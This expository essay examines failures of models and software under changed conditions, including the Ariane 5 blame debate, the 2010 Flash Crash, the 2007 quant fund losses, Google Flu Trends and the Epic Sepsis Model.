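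The failure was silent, and the Patriot had no built-in data recorder that could have helped reveal it. US commanders decided against attaching external recorders because they feared one might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, and so had the data to send. A correct clock would not have guaranteed an interception. In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), GAO found that two principal documents did not support the project manager's claim that Patriots had succeeded against 70 percent of the Scuds.

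### The argument over blame

*Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) blamed the Ariane 5 crash on a missing precondition, a formal statement of what must be true when a routine is called. In design by contract, programmers write preconditions into each routine, along with postconditions, which state what will be true when it finishes. Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed, has both built in. Jézéquel and Meyer argued that the engineers were entitled to leave out the overflow check on Ariane 4, because they had shown that the overflow could not happen there. In their view, the mistake was to reuse the routine on another rocket when nothing in the code stated its limit. They argued that a precondition would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because reviewers would have compared it with the values expected on Ariane 5.

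Garlington (1997), who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, was not persuaded by Jézéquel and Meyer's argument. His *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* begins with the precondition they had offered as an example. It tested an integer, but the fault occurred while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the unit would have failed before reaching the test. The precondition also set no lower limit. Both mistakes are easy to fix, but two experts made them while knowing exactly what had gone wrong, which suggests that engineers without that knowledge would have been even more likely to get the precondition wrong.

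Garlington's more serious objection was that the reviewers would have had nothing to compare the limit with, because the partners had left the trajectory out of the specification. Leaving the check on in flight would not have helped either, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and on this rocket any exception shut down the processor.

Garlington thought a test of the whole system was a better safeguard than a precondition. The project had planned to include the real inertial units in its full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of them instead, because the engineers considered the units already qualified and doubted that artificial signals would be precise enough. After the crash, investigators ran the unit's software in a simulation with the actual trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight. That is unusually good evidence for Garlington's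 view, since nobody can rerun the reviews to find out whether anyone would have noticed a precondition.

The Board gave some support to both sides. It said a test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. It also said every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits, which would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5.

The claim that Eiffel itself would have avoided the bug did not last. Dewar (1997), in *Re: Papers on the Ariane-5 crash and Design by Contract*, said anyone could claim the same for a favourite language, even assembly language. In a newsgroup post of June 2000, Meyer denied that using Eiffel would have been enough by itself, and based his argument instead on the habits that go with it.

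Le Lann objected to calling the failure a software error, because a chip that did the conversion with the same 16 bits would have caused the same crash. How many bits the number needs depends on how the rocket flies, which a programmer cannot be expected to guess. In *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, he added that only someone who knew the whole launcher could have said that alignment was unnecessary after lift-off. The next two Ariane 5 rockets flew with it switched off.

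Most of these writers favoured the remedy they already taught or practised. In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) reported hearing programmers blame a programming error, test engineers blame inadequate testing and managers blame poor management. He himself blamed a failure to manage risk. The engineers' decision to leave the variable unprotected was sound when they made it, but nobody reviewed it when the rocket changed.

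Each remedy depends on testing the Ariane 5 trajectory against the 16-bit limit. A full simulation does this even if nobody knows the limit exists, so it was the surer way to save Flight 501. But a simulation covers only the trajectories that somebody thinks to try, whereas a written limit can also be checked when the software is reused on the next rocket. The written limit has to be a number. Four days before the attack, the Patriot crews received a written warning about "very long" run times, but it did not say how many hours that meant, so they could not tell that they had passed the limit.

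## Trading programs in August 2007 and May 2010

Trading programs respond to prices and volumes that result partly from their own trades and those of similar programs. A trading rule can therefore work for years and then fail because too many others are using it, or because other programs react to it.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. One program that sold by a simple rule seems to have played a large part. In August 2007, a group of hedge funds suffered record losses in three days, probably because they held many of the same shares and sold them at the same time.

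### A program that sold by volume

Share prices were already falling on 6 May because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its large shareholdings against further losses. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so a seller gains if the index falls.

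The standard account of the May 2010 crash is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the US regulators for futures and for shares. According to MarketWatch's summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the selling program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long it took.

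This is a reasonable way to sell a large order. The program slows down when trading is thin and speeds up when it is busy, so it shouldn't swamp the market. But it relies on the unstated assumption that high volume means there are many buyers who want to keep what they buy. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives an average volume of about 2.4 million contracts a day, or 5,900 a minute, for the three days before 6 May. At that pace the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes, but on 6 May it finished in 20 minutes.

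Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and hold only a small stock of contracts at any time. They soon resold what they had bought, often to each other. Each resale added to the trading volume without bringing in a buyer who wanted to keep the contract.

In a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 contracts are traded in the minute before the program starts, and other trading stays at that level. Suppose also that each contract the program sells changes hands ten times within the minute, counting the original sale.

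| Minute | Program sells | Volume from those contracts | Other trading | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 17,100 | 10,000 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 2,439 | 24,390 | 10,000 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 3,095 | 30,950 | 10,000 | 40,950 |

By the fourth minute, the program's own sales have led it to sell more than three times as fast as in the first, although no new buyers have arrived. If nobody resold the contracts, its sales would settle at about 989 a minute. If each contract changed hands ten times, they would level off at 9,000 a minute. With twelve trades per contract, they would keep growing, because each contract sold would lead the program to sell another 0.09 × 12 = 1.08 in the next minute.

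Trading volume was misleading in the actual crash. In the 15 seconds before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. The buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The price fell 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds, after falling about 3 percent in the previous four minutes. Kyle concluded in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the burst of reselling made the program sell faster and probably increased its effect on the price.

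The same company had sold at least as many contracts in one day during the previous year. That time it used both human traders and programs that also took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The pause was a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange pauses trading if such a chain would move the E-mini more than 6 index points. During a pause, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new starting price.

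After the pause the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 p.m. it was nearly back to its level before the drop. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, finishing at about 2:51. It therefore sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, but it did no visible harm once there were enough buyers.

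The exchange had paused trading only in the futures. In the stock market, many firms had built pauses into their own trading systems, and the sudden fall triggered many of them at about the same time. People at these firms then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades later, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms reduced their trading or withdrew. Stopping is a sensible precaution for one firm when prices move outside the range its program can handle, but the market needs other firms to keep trading.

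Market makers have a duty to offer both to buy and to sell at all times. They often met this duty with "stub quotes", which were offers at absurd prices, such as one cent, that they didn't expect anyone to accept. A market order trades at the best price available, and traders who place one assume that price will be reasonable. When the real offers disappeared, some market orders matched stub quotes. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000.

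Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 stocks and funds, at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40. But over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the attention paid to the large seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. The seller did more than half of its selling while prices were rising, and nobody else in the market knew how large the order was.

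The percentages understate the seller's importance, because total sales include every resale. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts, more than the gap of about 30,000. Prices might still have fallen without the program, since some of the buyers may have bought only because prices had dropped.

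The 5 percent figure may also result from the rule itself. If volume nearly doubles from one minute to the next, 9 percent of the previous minute's volume is only about 5 percent of the current minute's.

High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trades of every E-mini account, more than 15,000 in all, on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour before the crash. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small number compared with the 75,000-contract order. Their trading followed price changes the same way during the crash as before it. As prices fell, they bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause.

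In Kyle's view, high-frequency traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, although their selling made the fall worse. This fits the official account well, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the regulators relied partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' study.

Another article called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, presents suggestive evidence of a different problem, a breakdown in arbitrage between futures and shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, normally buy futures when they become cheap and sell the matching shares, so buyers in the stock market absorb some of the selling in futures. If arbitrage did break down, the seller depended on buyers in the futures market alone, and volume was an even poorer guide than usual to how much the market could absorb.

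The regulators did not blame market manipulation (Mother Jones 2010, quoting the New York Times). In April 2015, however, US prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. He had used spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. A program that treats waiting orders as evidence of supply will then respond to supply that doesn't exist. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016.

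His plea did not settle what caused the Flash Crash. Some commentators doubted that such a small trader could have had so large an effect, and if he did, the market was alarmingly fragile. Nobody can rerun the trading programs to see whether the crash happens again, as investigators could with the Ariane 5 software, because the firms involved keep them secret.

### Three days of losses in August 2007

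Quantitative funds use formulas to choose shares. Many of these funds are market-neutral, meaning that they buy some shares and sell short an equal value of others. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, which makes money if their price falls. A rise or fall in the whole market should therefore make little difference to a market-neutral fund.

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds suffered heavy losses, and the press reported returns of between −5 and −30 percent for the month so far. Goldman Sachs' chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the usual bell curve, nobody would expect even one such day in the history of the universe. It is much more likely that the funds' estimates of risk were wrong.

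Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to the difference. For example, if three shares returned +4, +1 and −2 percent, the average is +1 percent, so the strategy sells the first short, takes no position in the second and buys an equal amount of the third. It makes money when prices partly reverse, as they often do after a hurried sale, and loses money when they keep moving the same way, for example because a large seller hasn't finished.

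The losses depend on leverage, which is the total value of a fund's positions divided by its own money. A fund with $100 million of shares bought and $100 million sold short has leverage of 2:1 if it has $100 million of its own, and 8:1 if it has only $25 million. Khandani and Lo thought 8:1 was a realistic figure. Their simulation gave these daily returns:

| Leverage | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August |
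|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| 8:1 | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, a fund that started on 7 August with $100 million would have had about $75 million left on the evening of the 9th. It would have recovered to about $93 million the next day if it had kept all its positions, but only to about $84 million if it had sold half of them that evening.

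Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large market-neutral fund or trading desk had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares those funds had sold short. The similar funds lost money and reduced their positions, which moved prices further in the same directions. Khandani and Lo called these decisions "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

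The funds could end up with similar shares without copying one another, because they searched the same historical data for patterns and many used the same commercial models to measure risk.

The timing supports this explanation. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August, so the early losses didn't come from a general fall in the market. The rebound on 10 August also suggests that forced selling caused the low prices, because bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect. Khandani and Lo stressed that their evidence was indirect.

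Their follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, used transactions data and found two bursts of selling, one on the morning of 1 August and another from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. The trouble had started earlier than it appeared from the daily losses. The paper also found signs that firms stopped providing money for market-making from 8 August, so the funds were losing buyers when they most needed them.

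### How a rule's popularity can make it fail

A fund usually tests a trading rule by calculating what it would have earned at past prices. The test treats those prices as fixed, but trading on the rule changes prices, and changes them more as more traders use it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fund owns $10 million of a share that trades $100 million a day. Selling the whole holding in one day would make up only a tenth of the trading, so the fund's managers reasonably conclude they can get out quickly. If twenty funds each own that much and all want to sell on the same day, they have $200 million to sell, twice the normal daily volume. Each fund's calculation is correct only while the others aren't selling.

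Khandani and Lo found that the simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007. They attributed the decline partly to increased competition as more money went into such strategies. Funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. A fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to match the return that 2:1 leverage produced in 1998.

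A strategy's popularity can also make its danger harder to see. Funds that buy falling shares and sell rising ones dampen price movements, and Khandani and Lo suggested that the growth of these funds might help explain why US share prices had become less volatile over the previous decade. A risk model fitted to those years will estimate low risk, even though some of the low volatility may come from funds that will stop buying, or start selling, once they lose enough money.

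In simulation, the same strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered huge losses. In 2007, it lost heavily because of trouble in another part of the financial system. Crowding is a plausible reason for the difference, because far more money was following such strategies by 2007. Financial markets had also become more closely connected, which may be another reason.

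### Circuit breakers since 2010

A circuit breaker pauses trading, or blocks trades, when prices move too far. In June 2010, weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, which it had worked on with the exchanges. Trading in any S&P 500 share would pause for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. From 2013 the exchanges replaced this system with moving price bands, which block trades outside the band and pause trading if the price stays at its edge.

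On 24 August 2015 this system paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 shares and funds. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned, partly because traders found it hard to value a fund while trading in those shares was paused. The pauses prevented trades at absurd prices but also left other traders without prices they needed.

A separate breaker covers the whole US stock market. It did not trigger during the Flash Crash, and regulators later made it more sensitive, so that a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On three of those days the index closed lower than it had been when the pause began. In 2010 a five-second pause was enough to stop the fall, because many investors were willing to buy at the lower prices once they had time to react. A pause can't reverse a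 fall when investors have good reason to think shares are worth less.

Neither type of circuit breaker would have helped much in August 2007, because the losses built up over days from small movements in many different shares, and the index rose on two of the three worst days.

Central banks have since considered whether AI could cause similar crowding. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that more advanced AI trading programs could in the future lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way to a shock. The same year, the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a well-known experiment on herding, using language models (AI programs trained on text) in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people had, and were less likely to follow the crowd.

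That is mildly reassuring about herding in which traders copy the trades they see, but less so about a repeat of August 2007, when funds seem to have chosen similar shares separately because they used similar data and methods. Firms that rely on the same AI model could do this too, even if the model never copies other traders' trades.

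## Google Flu Trends and a hospital sepsis alarm

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated flu levels from people's Google searches. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Like the quantitative funds' risk models, both are formulas fitted to past records, and they became unreliable when the people being recorded changed.

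### From searches to a flu estimate

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports each week what percentage of visits to a sample of doctors are for flu-like illness. Its figures used to appear one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, tried to estimate the current figure from Google searches. They took the 50 million most common US queries from 2003 to 2008 and counted how often people in each state entered each one per week. They divided each count by the total number of searches in that state and week.

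The formula that turned searches into an estimate was short:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches related to flu. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), β₀ and β₁ are constants fitted to the data, and ε is the error. If β₁ were 1, doubling Q would raise an estimate of P from 2 percent to about 3.9 percent.

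The hard part was deciding which searches to count in Q. Ginsberg and colleagues tried each query alone in the formula for each of nine US regions, fitting 450 million models in total. They ranked the queries by how well each one's estimates matched CDC figures left out of the fitting. Adding up the top 45 gave the best results. All 45 had some connection with flu, although the program that chose them used no medical knowledge. Nineteen of the next 55 had no connection with flu, including some about high school basketball, a winter sport. Accuracy dropped steeply when they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

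The final formula's estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures used to fit it. On 42 later weeks, which were not used to fit the formula or choose its queries, the correlation was 0.97. This was a proper test, but it covered only one additional flu season, which was an ordinary one. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were always twice the true figure would score a perfect 1.

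Ginsberg and colleagues did not offer the method as a replacement for the CDC's reports. They warned that flu searches by worried healthy people during a pandemic, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, could push the estimates up.

### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

Swine flu, a new H1N1 virus, reached the United States in spring 2009, within months of the launch of Google Flu Trends, and the service's estimates were too low. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that the correlation with the CDC figures fell to 0.29 from the end of March to the beginning of August. In the larger autumn wave the correlation was 0.92, and the estimates peaked in the right week. But over the whole pandemic period they were 1.4 percentage points too low on average, more than five times the average shortfall in earlier seasons. Live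 Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short* reported that the service had missed the outbreak entirely, which is roughly true of the first wave but not of the second.

Almost half of the search volume in the original model came from queries about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and "pnumonia" (a common misspelling). During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the model implied for the number of doctor visits. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the CDC figures closely.

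Google updated the model in September 2009 to use about 160 queries instead of about 40, with more of them about flu itself. The new model's estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC figures, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the engineers had trained the model on that wave. Cook and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, still wrote that including a pandemic gave them "added confidence" in future estimates.

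From August 2011 to September 2013, the updated model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50 percent too high in the 2011–12 season, and at one point the following winter they were more than double the CDC's figures. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the model also placed that winter's flu peak three weeks late.

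The errors followed a pattern that Google could have used to correct them, since an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next. In tests up to 2013, Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points. A forecast based on the CDC's earlier figures was off by 0.31, and one that combined both sources was off by 0.23.

### Luck, changed searches and a changed search engine

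With 50 million candidates, some queries will match the flu figures by luck. Even one in a million would be 50 queries, more than the original model used. The model's 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions) overstate the evidence, because flu tends to rise and fall in many regions together and the data covered only four winters. Any query that became more common every winter had a good chance of a high score.

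Searches for bronchitis and pneumonia, however, have a real connection with flu, so luck cannot explain everything. They failed in 2009 because people who had flu, or were worried about it, searched differently. This is a concept shift, since the same searches now corresponded to a different amount of illness. Cook and colleagues also cite evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the CDC's percentage even if no more people were ill.

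Alarming news reports in the winter of 2012–13, the usual explanation for the overestimates, may have made that winter's errors worse by leading healthy people to search for flu. But the estimates had been too high since 2011, and the 2009 model had handled earlier scares, including one over bird flu in 2005–06.

Changes to the search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google announced that it had started suggesting additional search terms, so someone who looked up flu might see a suggestion to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" would return possible diagnoses, which may have led people to look up the difference between a cold and flu. Searches on both subjects rose and fell closely with the errors in the flu estimates. The long run of overestimates began two months after the first announcement.

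This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the full list of queries and outsiders could not check how much each one contributed. But the mechanism is plausible. The flu model depended on people reaching each query in the same way as before, and engineers who wanted to make searching easier had no reason to think about it. Suggestions based on other people's searches could also create positive feedback, with each click making a suggestion more common.

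Google revised the model again in 2013. In March 2014, Live Science reported that a preliminary analysis of the flu season after that revision suggested the problem remained. Google revised the model once more in 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

### A forecast from one number

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google's estimates with a rule they called the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's percentage of flu-related visits will be the same as last week's. It uses only the CDC's latest figure and has no constants to fit.

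They tested the recency heuristic on every week for which Google's estimates exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. For each week, they used the estimate from the version of Google's model running at the time. The heuristic was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The heuristic also had the smaller error in most weeks in each of the ten regions the CDC was by then using. A linear regression on the same CDC number did about as well as the heuristic.

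The main test favoured the heuristic in one respect, because it used figures that the CDC had revised as late reports came in. A forecaster at the time would not have had these revisions. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with the first published figures, where these were available, the heuristic's average error rose to 0.27 points and Google's to 0.42. The regression did slightly better than the heuristic, at 0.24. Flu-like illness made up about 1.9 percent of visits in those weeks, so even the smaller errors were not trivial.

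The CDC published each week's figure on the following Friday, so the heuristic's forecast for a week was available only near the end of that week. Google updated its estimate daily, which was in principle an advantage for anyone who needed a figure on a Monday. But even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better projection of current flu than Google did.

Using older data would not necessarily have helped. Predicting each week from the same week a year earlier gave an average error of 0.73 points, because flu seasons differ a lot and this rule missed the swine flu.

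### Bias, variance and noise

Why can a forecast improve when it ignores nearly all the data? One answer comes from splitting the expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Fitting the same kind of model to many samples of past data produces a set of predictions. *Bias* is the difference between their average and the true average. *Variance* measures how much they differ from sample to sample. *Noise* is the scatter in the outcome itself, which no model can remove.

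Suppose the true average is 5 and the noise variance is 1. A rule that always predicts 4 has a bias of 1 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A flexible model might be right on average but have a variance of 2.25, because it picks up accidental patterns in each sample. Its error is then 0 + 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, so the crude rule is more accurate. With four times as much data, the flexible model's variance would typically fall to about 0.56 and its error to about 1.56, making it more accurate than the rule.

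Ignoring data can therefore help when there is too little of it to fit a model reliably. It can also help when the data come from conditions that no longer hold, a problem that collecting more of the same data would not fix. Katsikopoulos and colleagues thought both reasons might apply to the flu forecasts but could not separate them because Google had kept its model secret. The second reason seems more important after 2011, since the forecasts were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, which looks like bias rather than chance.

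Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, accepted that the heuristic had beaten Google's model but disagreed about the reason. In her view, a model's success depends on whether it adapts to change, not on whether it is simple. If the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu jumps from 2 to 5 and stays there, a model fitted to the old level is wrong by 3 points every week until someone corrects it. The recency heuristic is wrong by 3 points only in the first week, because the next week it predicts 5.

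When flu levels are steady, the heuristic is less accurate than forecasting the long-run average, because it carries the noise in last week's figure into the forecast. Castle points out that this doubles the error variance. If the noise has a variance of 1, a forecaster who knows the long-run average has an expected squared error of 1, compared with 2 for one who copies last week's figure. The heuristic also fails during exponential growth. When cases double every week, it always predicts half the actual number.

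In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues tested a version of the rule that also projects the latest trend. If the figure rose from 2 to 4 last week, the new rule predicts 6. If the figure doubles again to 8, this prediction is still too low, though closer than the original rule's 4. If the epidemic has peaked, it is too high. On the flu data, the new rule's average error was only slightly smaller than the original's, and its error as a percentage of the true figure was larger.

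Castle also argued that large searches for predictors are safe if the threshold for accepting one is strict enough. If each irrelevant candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, a search of 10,000 accepts one on average. A search of 50 million would accept 5,000, so Google would have needed a much stricter threshold. Katsikopoulos and colleagues replied that reducing 50 million queries to 45 had not prevented Google's model from failing. Even a predictor that passes a strict threshold because of a real relationship can fail if that relationship later changes.

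A model called ARGO, which combines Google searches with recent official figures, supports Castle's main point. According to *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, ARGO was twice as accurate as a method that combined Google's own flu estimates with past figures. The searches contained useful information, but a model needed recent official figures to keep its estimates from drifting.

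### The dispute over human heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, one of the four researchers who made the flu comparison, has argued for decades that simple rules often work well for people. The opposing tradition began with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty* described how people estimate probabilities with a few heuristics and the errors that result.

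One of these heuristics, availability, is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. Words that start with K are easier to think of, and most people chose the first, although K is about twice as common in third place.

Another heuristic, representativeness, is to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. In a later experiment, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been active against discrimination as a student. Most rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

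Gigerenzer's view, known as *ecological rationality*, is that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to the environment where someone uses it. The letter experiment illustrates this. Tversky and Kahneman used five consonants that are all more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, but most consonants are more common as the first, so someone who relied on ease of recall would usually have been right about a consonant picked at random. Gigerenzer also objected that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and that far fewer people make the mistake about Linda when asked how many of 100 such women fit each description.

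Tversky and Kahneman had a good answer to both objections. They had reported that asking about numbers of people reduces the error, and had written in their 1974 article that the heuristics are generally useful. Like researchers who study optical illusions, they chose questions on which these shortcuts fail because the wrong answers reveal that people are using heuristics. But the share of wrong answers to such questions is a poor measure of how often people make mistakes in daily life.

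Evidence from outside the laboratory supports Gigerenzer's side. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a rule that managers use to decide which customers are still active. The managers assume that customers who have bought something in the last nine months will buy again and that the others won't. This rule was wrong about 23 percent of an airline's customers, while a standard statistical model was wrong about 27 percent. For a clothing firm, the rule's error rate was 17 percent and the model's was 25 percent. The two methods tied for an online CD shop.

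It is harder to establish whether people can tell what kind of situation they are in. Gigerenzer, in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, says research indicates that people rely on recent experience alone only in unstable situations, where the distant past is a poor guide. If that is generally so, people check a condition that most programs do not. The flu comparison can't show whether people do this, because the researchers proposed their rule after Google's model had failed, when the instability was already clear. The K experiment is evidence that people don't always check, since they used ease of recall without noticing that it was misleading for that letter.

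The two views are more compatible than the tone of the dispute suggests. Tversky and Kahneman showed that people use heuristics in situations where they do not apply, without noticing. Gigerenzer showed that heuristics often apply to a wide range of situations, where they can beat more complicated methods.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4 percent increase in deaths. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a sepsis model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets.

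*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early test. It covered more than 38,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. About 7 percent of the patients developed sepsis. The model missed two thirds of them, though it produced alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

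A common measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring would get 0.5. The Michigan result was 0.63. Other outside tests of the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

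The original model probably performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. These orders correlate with sepsis in past records, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order comes too late to give the doctor new information.

Covid-19 then changed the mix of patients in hospitals. Across 24 US hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by about 43 percent around the time the first Covid patients arrived, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. Covid can cause fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, as sepsis does, and many people with less serious conditions were staying away. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since severe Covid can lead to sepsis, but staff already under strain had more alerts to check.

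Epic objected that the Michigan test had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If so, the model depended on that tuning to work as intended. Hospitals often adopted such tools without testing them on their own patients.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025, on 227,091 hospital visits, of which 7,401 involved sepsis. The original model ran on the same patients without sending alerts, so the two could be compared directly.

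The revised model was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases it could score. The threshold was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though each site had tuned the model to its own records. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or flood its staff with alerts.

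Most alerts are still false, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. Out of 1,000 Michigan visits in the test, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model caught 25 of them. It also flagged about 163 of the other 959, or 17 percent, so only 13 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. At the other sites, 20 to 26 percent did.

Even this figure may make the model sound more accurate than it seems to staff on a ward, because an alert counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. When Wong and colleagues counted a high score as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found one correct score for every 21 to 35 high scores. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

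The revised model's stated limit is more specific than the Patriot warning about "very long" run times. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10 to 30 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was 30 percent, catching 60 percent of the remaining cases means catching about 42 percent of the total.

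The definition of sepsis is another problem, because it counts only patients for whom doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. It therefore excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and give antibiotics, which makes it more likely that the patient will count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the revised model was introduced. This is only partly reassuring, because the original model was already sending alerts and could have influenced the earlier rates in the same way.

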